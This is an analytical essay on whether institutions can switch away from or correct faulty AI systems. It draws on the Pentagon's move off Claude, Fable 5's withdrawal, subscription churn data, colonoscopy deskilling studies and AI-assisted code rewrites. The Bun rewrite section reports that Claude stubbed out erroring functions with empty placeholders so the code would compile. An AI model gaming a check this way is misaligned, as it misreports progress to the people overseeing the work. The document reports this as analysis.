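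Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. Most of that difference may have nothing to do with the change of supplier, since the official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. A better test of the change would give the same staff the same tasks before and after it, with equal access to tools.

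### The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon kept using Claude while it looked for replacements, including during the conflict with Iran. Users of Anthropic's newest models had no such transition period when they lost access in June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said this left it no choice but to disable both models for everyone, and it did so that night.

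Officials had told Anthropic that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which kept users from reaching the powerful cybersecurity abilities of the underlying model, Mythos. The company replied that the technique was narrow and probably worked on other companies' models too. This withdrawal was more like correcting a fault than the Pentagon's was, although the suspected fault was a security weakness rather than a proxy failure.

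The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

There is little evidence of what customers lost. Neither Kahn nor Bove reported how many missed deadlines, moved to a rival or lost money. Anthropic apologized for the disruption and said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is a poor measure of the damage, because many of those people may have used Fable 5 only occasionally.

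Customers could also fall back on older Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Most could probably continue with a weaker model and no new contract. Those who needed abilities the older models lacked could try another supplier or wait. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so many could postpone the work.

Fable 5 was also too new for most customers to have reorganized their work around it, so their switching costs had little time to grow.

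Older versions from the same supplier are a good fallback when only the latest model has the fault. They would not have helped if the Commerce Department had withdrawn every Claude model, or if the older models had shared the fault. To protect itself against losing a supplier entirely, a company would need a second supplier and would need to have tested its most important tasks on that supplier's model.

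### How readily consumers change AI subscriptions

Individual subscribers have no security review to pass and can usually cancel at the end of the month. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied how often these subscribers leave, using 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and followed each anonymous consumer over time.

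People often have several cards, so the records could miss some of their subscriptions. The researchers therefore limited their main analysis to months when a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid at least one of the four companies, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less.

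The study found that annual retention, the share of paying customers who still subscribed a year later, ranged from 20% to 45% across the major providers. OpenAI had the highest rate, with about 77% of customers still paying after one month and 45% after a year, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Annual retention for Netflix and Spotify was close to 70%, according to the same article.

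OpenAI's figures suggest that many people leave after a brief trial. The company lost 23% of new customers in the first month. Over the next eleven months, it lost an average of only about 5% of the remaining customers each month, which reduced the share who stayed from 77% to 45%. Some of those who stay may be quite attached to the service, even though the annual figure makes customers look disloyal.

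Low retention also does not show where people went. Suppose 100 people subscribe to a service and 45 are still paying a year later. The other 55 might all have moved to a rival, or they might have gone back to free chatbots or stopped using AI. Retention is 45% either way, but only a move to a rival would show that people switch suppliers easily.

The timing of the changes is better evidence. Egan and colleagues found that switching increased around major model releases. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people who moved to it from another provider or renewed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. If 4 in 100 people normally did so, a 25% rise would make it 5 in 100. Better models therefore attract some customers, but most people do not change providers with each release.

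Another study, *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, found little evidence that the leading AI models took users from each other. The study, which the University of Maryland's Smith School summarizes, used worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market. Both studies' findings can be true, because a launch might attract many new users to free apps while also persuading some paying customers to switch subscriptions.

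Egan and colleagues also built a mathematical model to work out why some people pay for two services. A person might simply like AI a great deal, or might find that the two services work well together. In this kind of model, the value of having both A and B is

U(A and B) = u_A + u_B + Γ

where u_A and u_B are the values of each service alone, and Γ is what a person gains or loses by combining them. A negative Γ means that the services partly duplicate each other.

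Suppose a user values ChatGPT at $35 a month and Claude at $30, and each costs $20. Having both is worth $45 to her, $20 less than the sum of their separate values, so Γ is −$20. She subscribes only to ChatGPT, because adding Claude would give her just $10 more value. If a new release raises Claude's value to $45 and Γ stays the same, she switches to Claude, because her gain after paying is $25 with Claude alone, $15 with ChatGPT alone, and $20 with both.

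The researchers found that consumers increasingly treat AI services as substitutes in this way. Paying for more than one service was common but became less so as the services' abilities expanded. Customers were also very sensitive to price. 凤凰网 reports an estimated price elasticity of demand of about −4.6, meaning a 1% price rise would reduce the number of paying users by about 4.6%. A supplier whose customers were locked in could raise prices and lose far fewer of them.

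As double subscriptions decline, fewer people who depend on AI have a second service ready if the first one fails. Someone with a single subscription has to set up another service first, which is easy for casual questions but slower for anyone with years of saved conversations and files.

The study leaves out business contracts, so these results may not apply to businesses. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts the AI companies' retention with a survey of business software suppliers, which kept a median of 91% of their annual revenue from existing customers. That figure measures revenue rather than customers, so it is not directly comparable with the AI companies' retention. But businesses also have to consider security, staff training and administrative controls, which give them more reason to stay with a supplier.

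Software built on AI often depends on a single model too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Only 35.8% of the applications used more than one model in the latest month of data. OpenRouter makes it fairly easy to try another model, so the other developers may be satisfied with the one they use rather than locked in. Still, developers who have never tested a second model don't know how much work a forced change would take.

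### Why changing suppliers is different from giving up AI

The evidence from 2026 suggests that even a large institution with strict security rules can change AI suppliers faster than pessimists feared. It does not show that such an institution could give up approval-trained AI altogether. The Pentagon moved from Claude to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which build the same general kind of chat assistant, so a flaw caused by approval training itself could have remained after the change.

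Removing Claude did not fully end the disagreement that led to its removal. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for freedom of use, then added limits on surveillance after a public and internal backlash. The limits resembled those that Anthropic had asked for. A buyer can switch suppliers and still get the feature it objected to, whether that is a contract term or a habit learned in training.

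Changing suppliers is also mainly a one-off cost, while giving up AI could raise costs every year. The Pentagon had mostly one-off expenses, such as new approvals, rebuilt software and time spent learning what mistakes another model makes.

Competition makes it easier to switch suppliers because each rival wants the customer. OpenAI, for example, had a commercial reason to get onto classified networks quickly. But an office that wanted to return to human analysts would have to recruit and train them, and no AI company would profit by helping.

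Egan and colleagues found a similar pattern among consumers, whose preferences for particular providers were much weaker than their preference for AI overall. According to 凤凰网, the correlation between people's preferences for OpenAI and for Anthropic was 0.89, so someone who valued one usually valued the other. People with such preferences could change suppliers often and still become more dependent on AI. But 97% of the consumers in the study did not pay any of the four companies, so the result is weak evidence of how dependent the public is.

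Drawing a lesson from the dispute, Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and said that its main aim was now to have several. Having several should make the next change of supplier easier, and it protects the department if one company falls behind or withdraws. It offers much less protection against a fault that all the models share, and it could encourage staff to rely on AI more.

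While the department was still removing Claude, one official told Vincent about instructing staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once, partly so that they would learn the skill. This is one manager's rule, but it shows how an office's reliance on AI could grow even as the department proved that it could do without a particular supplier.

None of this proves that a class-level switch would have failed. Claude had been on classified networks for less than two years, and it worked mostly on top of software that was still in place. The department probably still employed many people who had done the same work before Claude arrived. If Hegseth had banned all language models in February 2026, the military might have managed, with slower analysis and less of it.

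The staff who went back to Excel came closest to testing this. They still had the data and knew how to search it by hand, so they could do those tasks without AI. The official who described the change to Reuters called it wasteful but did not say how much longer the searches took or how many errors people made. Those figures would have been better evidence about giving up AI than how quickly the department replaced one model with another.

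## Whether people keep the skills to work without AI

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel in 2026 still had the skills to use it, but Clarke expects long reliance on AI to erode such skills. Some of the best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, because clinics record what doctors find both with and without AI. These clinics use image-recognition software rather than a model trained on human approval, but doctors could lose skill through disuse with either.

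### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, so the rate is a widely accepted measure of how well a doctor performs colonoscopies.

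Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. They averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

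The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which means doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients for every 1,000 they examined. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The doctors still found adenomas in about four-fifths as many patients as before, so working without AI remained a fallback, though a weaker one.

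### Whether the doctors lost skill

The study was observational. The researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so another change between the periods could have caused the fall.

The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

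The patients also differed between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. They could not fully adjust for why patients had a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

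On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Lost skill could explain both low rates if the software made up for only part of the loss. But a faster pace or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection on days with and without the software.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes another objection from critics. Neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, fell significantly. The first point is weak because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is close to the proportional fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance. The advanced adenomas are better evidence against a serious loss of skill, since doctors found about 6 per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, though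 these adenomas may simply be easier to see.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it surprising that they would lose skill to AI so quickly. A change in effort seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors who have stopped concentrating may recover as soon as the software is gone for good, but those who have forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like will need practice.

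A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a tool caused a decline in skill, or whether lost practice was the reason. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams with and without it in the same month. Randomly chosen teams would also get extra practice. If the extra practice prevented the decline, lost practice would be the likely cause.

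### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

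| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone.

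The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it first appears about whether doctors can still work well without AI. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to rely on it. The study was also small, so its result for them doesn't rule out a real fall from 28% to about 23%. It also left out growths under 5 mm, although these matter less for cancer.

A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison with Poland, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, when half of the examination rooms had the software. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while the others showed no significant change.

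The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they showed no decline, which suggests that alternating alone doesn't make doctors careless on days without AI. But all of them worked at one hospital, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss. The patients in rooms with and without AI may also have differed. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap to unmeasured differences between patients. It also says that studies of deskilling vary too much in length, population and method to settle the question.

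The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. The colonoscopy evidence is therefore a reason for concern about experts' skills, but it does not establish that AI erodes them. Most of it also covers months of use, while Clarke's argument is about decades.

### People who learn their work with AI

Someone who uses AI from the first day of training might never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose by starting to use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this by giving 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

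Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find and correct errors.

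Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
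| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. That suggests people can use AI and still learn, though it takes a few extra minutes. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

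The trial measured what people remembered right after about half an hour of work, and they were told to finish as fast as they could. An employee who uses the same library for a year might catch up. But Anthropic expects newer tools that do more of the programming themselves to harm learning more than the chat assistant did.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) surveys larger and longer studies, whose results differ. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4. The students did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more, with no detectable harm to exam scores. In Barcaui's trial with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.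 By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant improved unaided test scores among 211 people, and most of the gain remained after a week.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports some of the largest experiments, with 1,222 participants. AI helped people while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up more often. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

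Most of these studies tested school or laboratory tasks, so they are indirect evidence about professions. The evidence from colonoscopy trainees is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The software may have taught the AI-trained doctors what to look for, but with only three doctors in each group, one unusually good trainee could account for much of the gap.

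The less experienced doctors in Norway did not lose skill either. After adjustment for differences between patients, though, they had not improved by the third phase, which came about 17 months after the first on average. They may have already reached their normal level, or AI may have slowed their progress. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase, so the study could easily have missed a change.

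### How long each loss takes to repair

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls an expert's loss of skill the most straightforward kind to repair in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. It is also the easiest kind to notice, because the expert's results can be compared with earlier ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies each after losing the software. If their skill had faded, the loss was too small or too brief to show clearly over that many procedures. The study did not analyze their first week or month without AI separately, which would have better shown how quickly skills return.

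A newcomer has to learn the skill from the beginning. The trainees in Kraków had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the number needed for adequate detection at 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. A trainee who does five a week for 46 weeks a year needs a little over two years to reach 500. Canada's new pay advisers could need several years.

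This loss is also harder to see, because newcomers have no earlier record for comparison and good results with AI can hide the missing skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher with AI than they later did alone, while people who never asked for help later improved on their earlier scores. Hospital managers who look only at doctors' current results could therefore wrongly conclude that the doctors can manage without AI.

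Skills would take longest to recover if the schools and training posts that produce experts closed. Suppose a country needs 320 doctors who can do colonoscopies without AI. Each qualified doctor can train one other every two years, and every new doctor then becomes a teacher. If 160 qualified doctors remain, the country can reach 320 in two years. If only 10 remain, it needs ten years, because the number has to double five times, even if nobody retires. If none remain, the country has to bring in teachers from abroad or relearn the skill from books and trial and error.

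Each year of training also takes qualified doctors away from patients, and someone has to pay for it before it produces anything. Fan argues that education has been society's main way of recovering from technological change, because a new generation learned what the changed economy needed. Closing training institutions would make the other two losses harder to repair. But the medical school closures Clarke describes are still a prediction, and a school could respond to AI by changing what it teaches instead of closing.

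Employers might cut off the supply of experts earlier, by hiring fewer beginners. Fan cites studies that found junior hiring fell at companies that adopted AI. One of them, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

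Even the American figure is, by itself, weak evidence about the future supply of experts. If a profession trains 1,000 beginners a year, losing 19% of them leaves 810. That is enough if it needs 600 of them to become experts, but if it needs 900, it will be short within a decade or so. The supply also depends on what beginners practise, since a company could hire as many juniors as before and have AI do all the work they used to learn from.

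### When a lost skill would be needed again

People have lost many skills without regretting it. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe such changes as skill reallocation. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. They compare this to calculators and autopilot.

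The calculator supports their side. Few people can still do long division quickly, but calculators rarely give wrong answers, and someone who doubts one can check it with another. Autopilot is less reassuring. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. A pilot may need those skills within seconds of the autopilot failing.

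Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when automation is missing, impaired or misleading. They recommend regular periods of work with AI switched off. This may be easier to arrange in a clinic, where the software can be set to turn off on certain days, than in an office. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of participants used AI despite strict instructions not to.

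During an outage, people need their old skills only until the service returns, and another supplier may be able to shorten the wait. Losing those skills is even harder to defend when people need them to fix a fault in the AI itself. Suppose 100 patients have a flat, pale kind of growth that can become cancer. The software marks the growth in 60 of them, while a skilled doctor working alone would find it in 80. To improve the software, developers need doctors to supply images of the growths it misses. If doctors have learned to find only what the software marks, they will supply images from the same 60 patients, and the next version will miss the same kinds of growths.

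Something similar could happen with the hospital's letters if every available model left out unwelcome warnings. Doctors might see from patients' later health that something was wrong, but an inexperienced doctor would not know from that which sentence to add.

Repairing an AI system takes far fewer skilled people than doing its work by hand. Twenty experts might label enough images to correct the diagnostic software used across a country, but they could not examine all the country's patients in the meantime. A country with only those twenty experts could still fix the software if it could tolerate the fault until the repair was finished.

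## What decides whether correction stays possible

Twenty experts can repair a country's diagnostic software only if somebody notices the fault, has the authority to order a repair, and gains enough from it to act. The seven cases differ on these three conditions, and on whether anything could take over during the change.

### The cases compared

The table treats the April 2025 update to GPT-4o separately from the model as a whole. It shows the position in December 2026.

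| Case | Time to recognize the fault | Substitute or fallback | Who bore the harm | Who could order a change | Time to correct | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | About 60 years, if it is a fault | Dvorak keyboard | Typists and employers | Each employer, but nobody for all | No general change | No |
| Farming | Early farmers never identified it | Foraging, until there were too many people | Farmers | Nobody | No general return | No |
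| LIBOR | At least two years | No agreed substitute until 2017 | The losing side of each contract | Regulators and legislators in several countries | 16 years | Yes |
| Phoenix | Four months | None at launch | Public servants, then taxpayers | Canada's government | About 15 years, if the 2031 date holds | No |
| GPT-4o update | Three days | Previous version | Users | OpenAI | About two days | Yes |
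| GPT-4o itself | Within 15 months | Newer models | Some users and their families | OpenAI | Six months after the first attempt | In ChatGPT, but not for all developers |
| Claude at the Pentagon | No proxy failure, but a contract dispute | Rival models, some awaiting approval | Staff, during the change | Defense secretary | Seven months | Yes |
| Colonoscopy skills | Still in dispute | Doctors working unaided | Patients, if skills fell | Each clinic | Unknown | No agreed fault to correct |

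Canada's government knew within months that its Phoenix pay system had a serious problem, but recognizing this early was of limited help because the government had no working system to return to. OpenAI, by contrast, still had the previous version of GPT-4o and could restore it without anyone else's agreement.

The lack of a substitute caused long delays, but it did not prevent correction where somebody had the power to get a substitute built. Regulators and banks spent years developing SOFR to replace LIBOR, and Canada is paying for Dayforce to replace its Phoenix pay system. Nobody could order everyone to abandon QWERTY or farming, and both persist. But QWERTY may not be worth correcting, and early farmers also lacked an alternative that could have fed them all.

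Correction also depended on whether the people harmed knew about the harm and could act on it. A public servant who isn't paid notices at once and has a union. Most LIBOR users lost little. Some of the people most at risk from GPT-4o campaigned to keep it. The hospital's patients would be in a weak position because they can't easily notice that a letter lacks a warning and have no contract with the AI company.

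A delay therefore seems likely to end if someone can order the change, has a reason to, and can find or build an alternative that handles the current workload. It could last indefinitely if one of these is missing and nothing is likely to restore it. Eight rows are too few to prove this, and in every completed AI case one approval-trained model replaced another. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others. For example, the protests over GPT-4o are evidence that attachment can delay a withdrawal, but not that an institution can become unable to withdraw.

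### An illustration of the correction window

A simple model shows how a delay can become permanent. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real system.

Suppose an AI system does 10 units of harm a year, where a unit might be $1 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, harm that continues forever has a present value of 10/0.05 = 200 units. Replacing the system would end the harm at once. The switching cost starts at 25 units and grows continuously at 50% a year, so after t years it is 25e^(0.5t). Replacing the system is worthwhile as long as that cost is below 200 units.

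The cost reaches 112 after three years, 185 after four and 305 after five. It passes 200 after ln(8)/0.5, or about 4.2, years. From then on, keeping the faulty system is cheaper than replacing it, even for someone who counts all the harm. The gain from correcting the system falls from 175 at the start to 88 after three years and 15 after four.

More generally, the window closes after

T = (1/g) × ln(sH / (rS₀))

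years, where H is the yearly harm, s is the share of it that the decider bears, r is the discount rate, S₀ is the starting switching cost, and g is that cost's growth rate. If the part inside the logarithm is below 1, correction never pays for the decider. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Correction stops paying after |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years |
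| The decider bears half the harm | 2.8 years |
| The decider bears a tenth of the harm | It never pays |
| The decider counts only the next five years of harm | 1.1 years |
| The replacement costs 4 a year more to run | 3.1 years |
| The switching cost grows at 25% a year | 8.3 years |
| Yearly harm also grows at 50% a year | It never stops paying |

A decider who bears a tenth of the total harm of 200 loses only 20 to it, less than the initial switching cost of 25. Correction would therefore leave the decider worse off from the first day, although it would leave everyone together 175 better off. A law that made the decider pay for all the harm would fix this if it arrived in year three, when switching would cost 112. If it arrived in year five, switching would cost 305, which is more than the full harm, so the decider would pay compensation and keep the system.

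If harm grows as fast as the switching cost, the value of correction stays at least eight times that cost, so correction remains worthwhile. This is plausible if both grow because more people use the system. A hospital that sends twice as many faulty letters does about twice the harm and has about twice as much work to move. But the switching cost can also rise because doctors forget how to write letters, without increasing the harm each letter does. Correction can then stop being worthwhile even though the harm stays the same.

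A replacement that costs more to run shortens the window because the extra cost cancels part of the yearly benefit. If the hospital's doctors cost 4 a year more than the model, ending 10 a year of harm yields a net gain of only 6.

A new substitute can make correction worthwhile again by lowering the switching cost. After six years that cost is about 502, and a substitute that cuts it to a tenth brings it down to about 50. If the cost then resumes its growth, correction stays worthwhile until about year 8.8. The decider who bears a tenth of the harm would still refuse, because the switching cost of 50 is more than their share of the harm, which is 20.

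The least realistic assumption is that the switching cost grows at the same rate forever. LIBOR's switching cost fell as old contracts expired, and a hospital's would level off once all the experienced doctors had left. If it levelled off below 200, the window for correction would never close. So whether the cost is growing doesn't by itself determine whether correction stays possible. Sienicki and Sienicki argue similarly that a widening gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them may leave a safe margin, while an unchanging gap may already be unsafe.

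### Using AI to make switching cheaper

AI may itself lower the cost of switching, because it can now rewrite large programs quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak, and cost around $165,000 at the supplier's listed prices.

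Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite it without AI. They could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime, so he says he would never have ordered the rewrite. Realistically, he would have kept the old code and gone on fixing the same kinds of errors. In terms of the model, AI made correction possible again after the window for it had closed.

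The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes a code conversion from before such tools existed. In 2021, around ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines. The newsletter estimates that this cost $2–4 million, or $21 to $42 a line, assuming $300,000 per engineer. Bun's rewrite cost about 31 cents a line, but that figure excludes Sumner's own time, and the two jobs were different.

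A fairer comparison uses Sumner's estimate for the same job. At $300,000 each, three engineers would have cost $900,000, so AI cut the cost by about four-fifths. In the illustrative model, a cut of that size would keep correction possible for more than three extra years.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agents was larger. Stephen Toub, in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The AI cost around $120,000, and the project also took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

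GitHub's team also avoided a common cause of delay by replacing one component at a time inside the working product. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then needs. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes in GitHub's rewrite, each of which people could review, and Engineer's Codex reports 135 releases along the way. Phoenix, by contrast, took over the government's payroll in two steps, two months apart.

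Both companies have a reason to present their results favourably. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, while GitHub sells Copilot. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the new Bun still had no numbered release, more than ten weeks after Sumner had merged it into the main code. But Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on it since June, and Sumner reports that the team had fixed all 19 known errors that the rewrite introduced. The rewrite worked, but it took longer than 11 days to finish.

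### Why cheap rewriting may not be enough

Bun was easy to check because it came with tests that worked whatever language the program was written in. On some systems, they make more than a million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed every test on every platform.

An old payroll system may have no such tests. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that AI lets a few engineers modernize multi-million-line systems in months. The essay responded to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines per engineer per month. Bun's rewrite went faster than that, so the essay looks too pessimistic about well-tested software. Its warning is more persuasive for governments and banks, where the rules may exist only in old code and the memories of former employees.

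The AI that does the rewriting may share the fault. At one stage Sumner asked Claude to get every part of Bun to compile into a program that a computer can run. Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The code then compiled but did not work as intended, a small proxy failure within the rewrite. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

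Those reviewers were also copies of Claude. They saw only the changes, with instructions to look for mistakes, and they caught serious bugs. So a model can check another copy's work when an error has definite consequences, such as a crash. But a missing warning in a patient's letter causes no crash, and if approval training has taught both the writer and the reviewer to favour reassuring letters, the reviewer might rate the letter without the warning higher.

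A rewrite normally aims to preserve what the old system does. Engineer's Codex says agents are good at rewrites because the existing program serves as the specification. But a faithful copy also reproduces faults. Claude carried over an indexing error from Bun's old code, and the error later caused crashes. The hospital wants its new system to keep the old letter format but change the judgement about what to include. AI could quickly reconnect the pharmacy's software to a new model, but somebody would still have to know which warnings patients need.

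Software is also only part of most switching costs. Suppose leaving a system would cost 500: 200 for rewriting software and 300 for contracts, retraining and lost service. If AI cuts the software cost by 80%, the total falls to 340, which is still more than the 200 of harm from staying. If software made up 400 of the 500, the same cut would bring the total to 180, which is less than the harm. The Pentagon's workflows are probably closer to the second case than Canada's Phoenix pay system is, because Canada was mainly short of people who understood the pay rules.

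Cheap rewriting could also create a new kind of dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI produces more software, control over the means of producing it becomes strategically important. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. A team in that position may need AI to maintain what AI wrote. Sumner's rewrite used a pre-release version of Fable 5, the model that Anthropic had to withdraw for 19 days in June. If the withdrawal order had come in early May, it might have interrupted the rewrite.

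Part of this problem can be solved. Sumner had Claude keep the new code close to the old so that people who knew the old version could still follow it. An institution could also use AI once to build something simpler. The hospital could have a coding agent write a program that fills in letter templates, then test the program and run it without AI. The agent's approval training would matter little if doctors had written the templates and could check the results.

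AI therefore makes changing suppliers much cheaper, and may help some institutions leave approval-trained AI altogether. But institutions may delay switching if they expect it to get cheaper. In the illustrative model, replacing the system in year three costs 112. If an institution waits until year six and then finds a substitute at a tenth of the price, its total cost is about 71, including three more years of harm and discounted to year three. If the substitute never arrives, it is too late to switch and the harm amounts to 200. Waiting is better only if the chance of getting the cheap substitute is above about 68%.

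### Exit plans under EU financial rules

Some institutions already have a legal duty to prepare for leaving a supplier. Since January 2025, Article 28 of the European Union's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA, 2022) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for each outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulations or giving clients a worse service.

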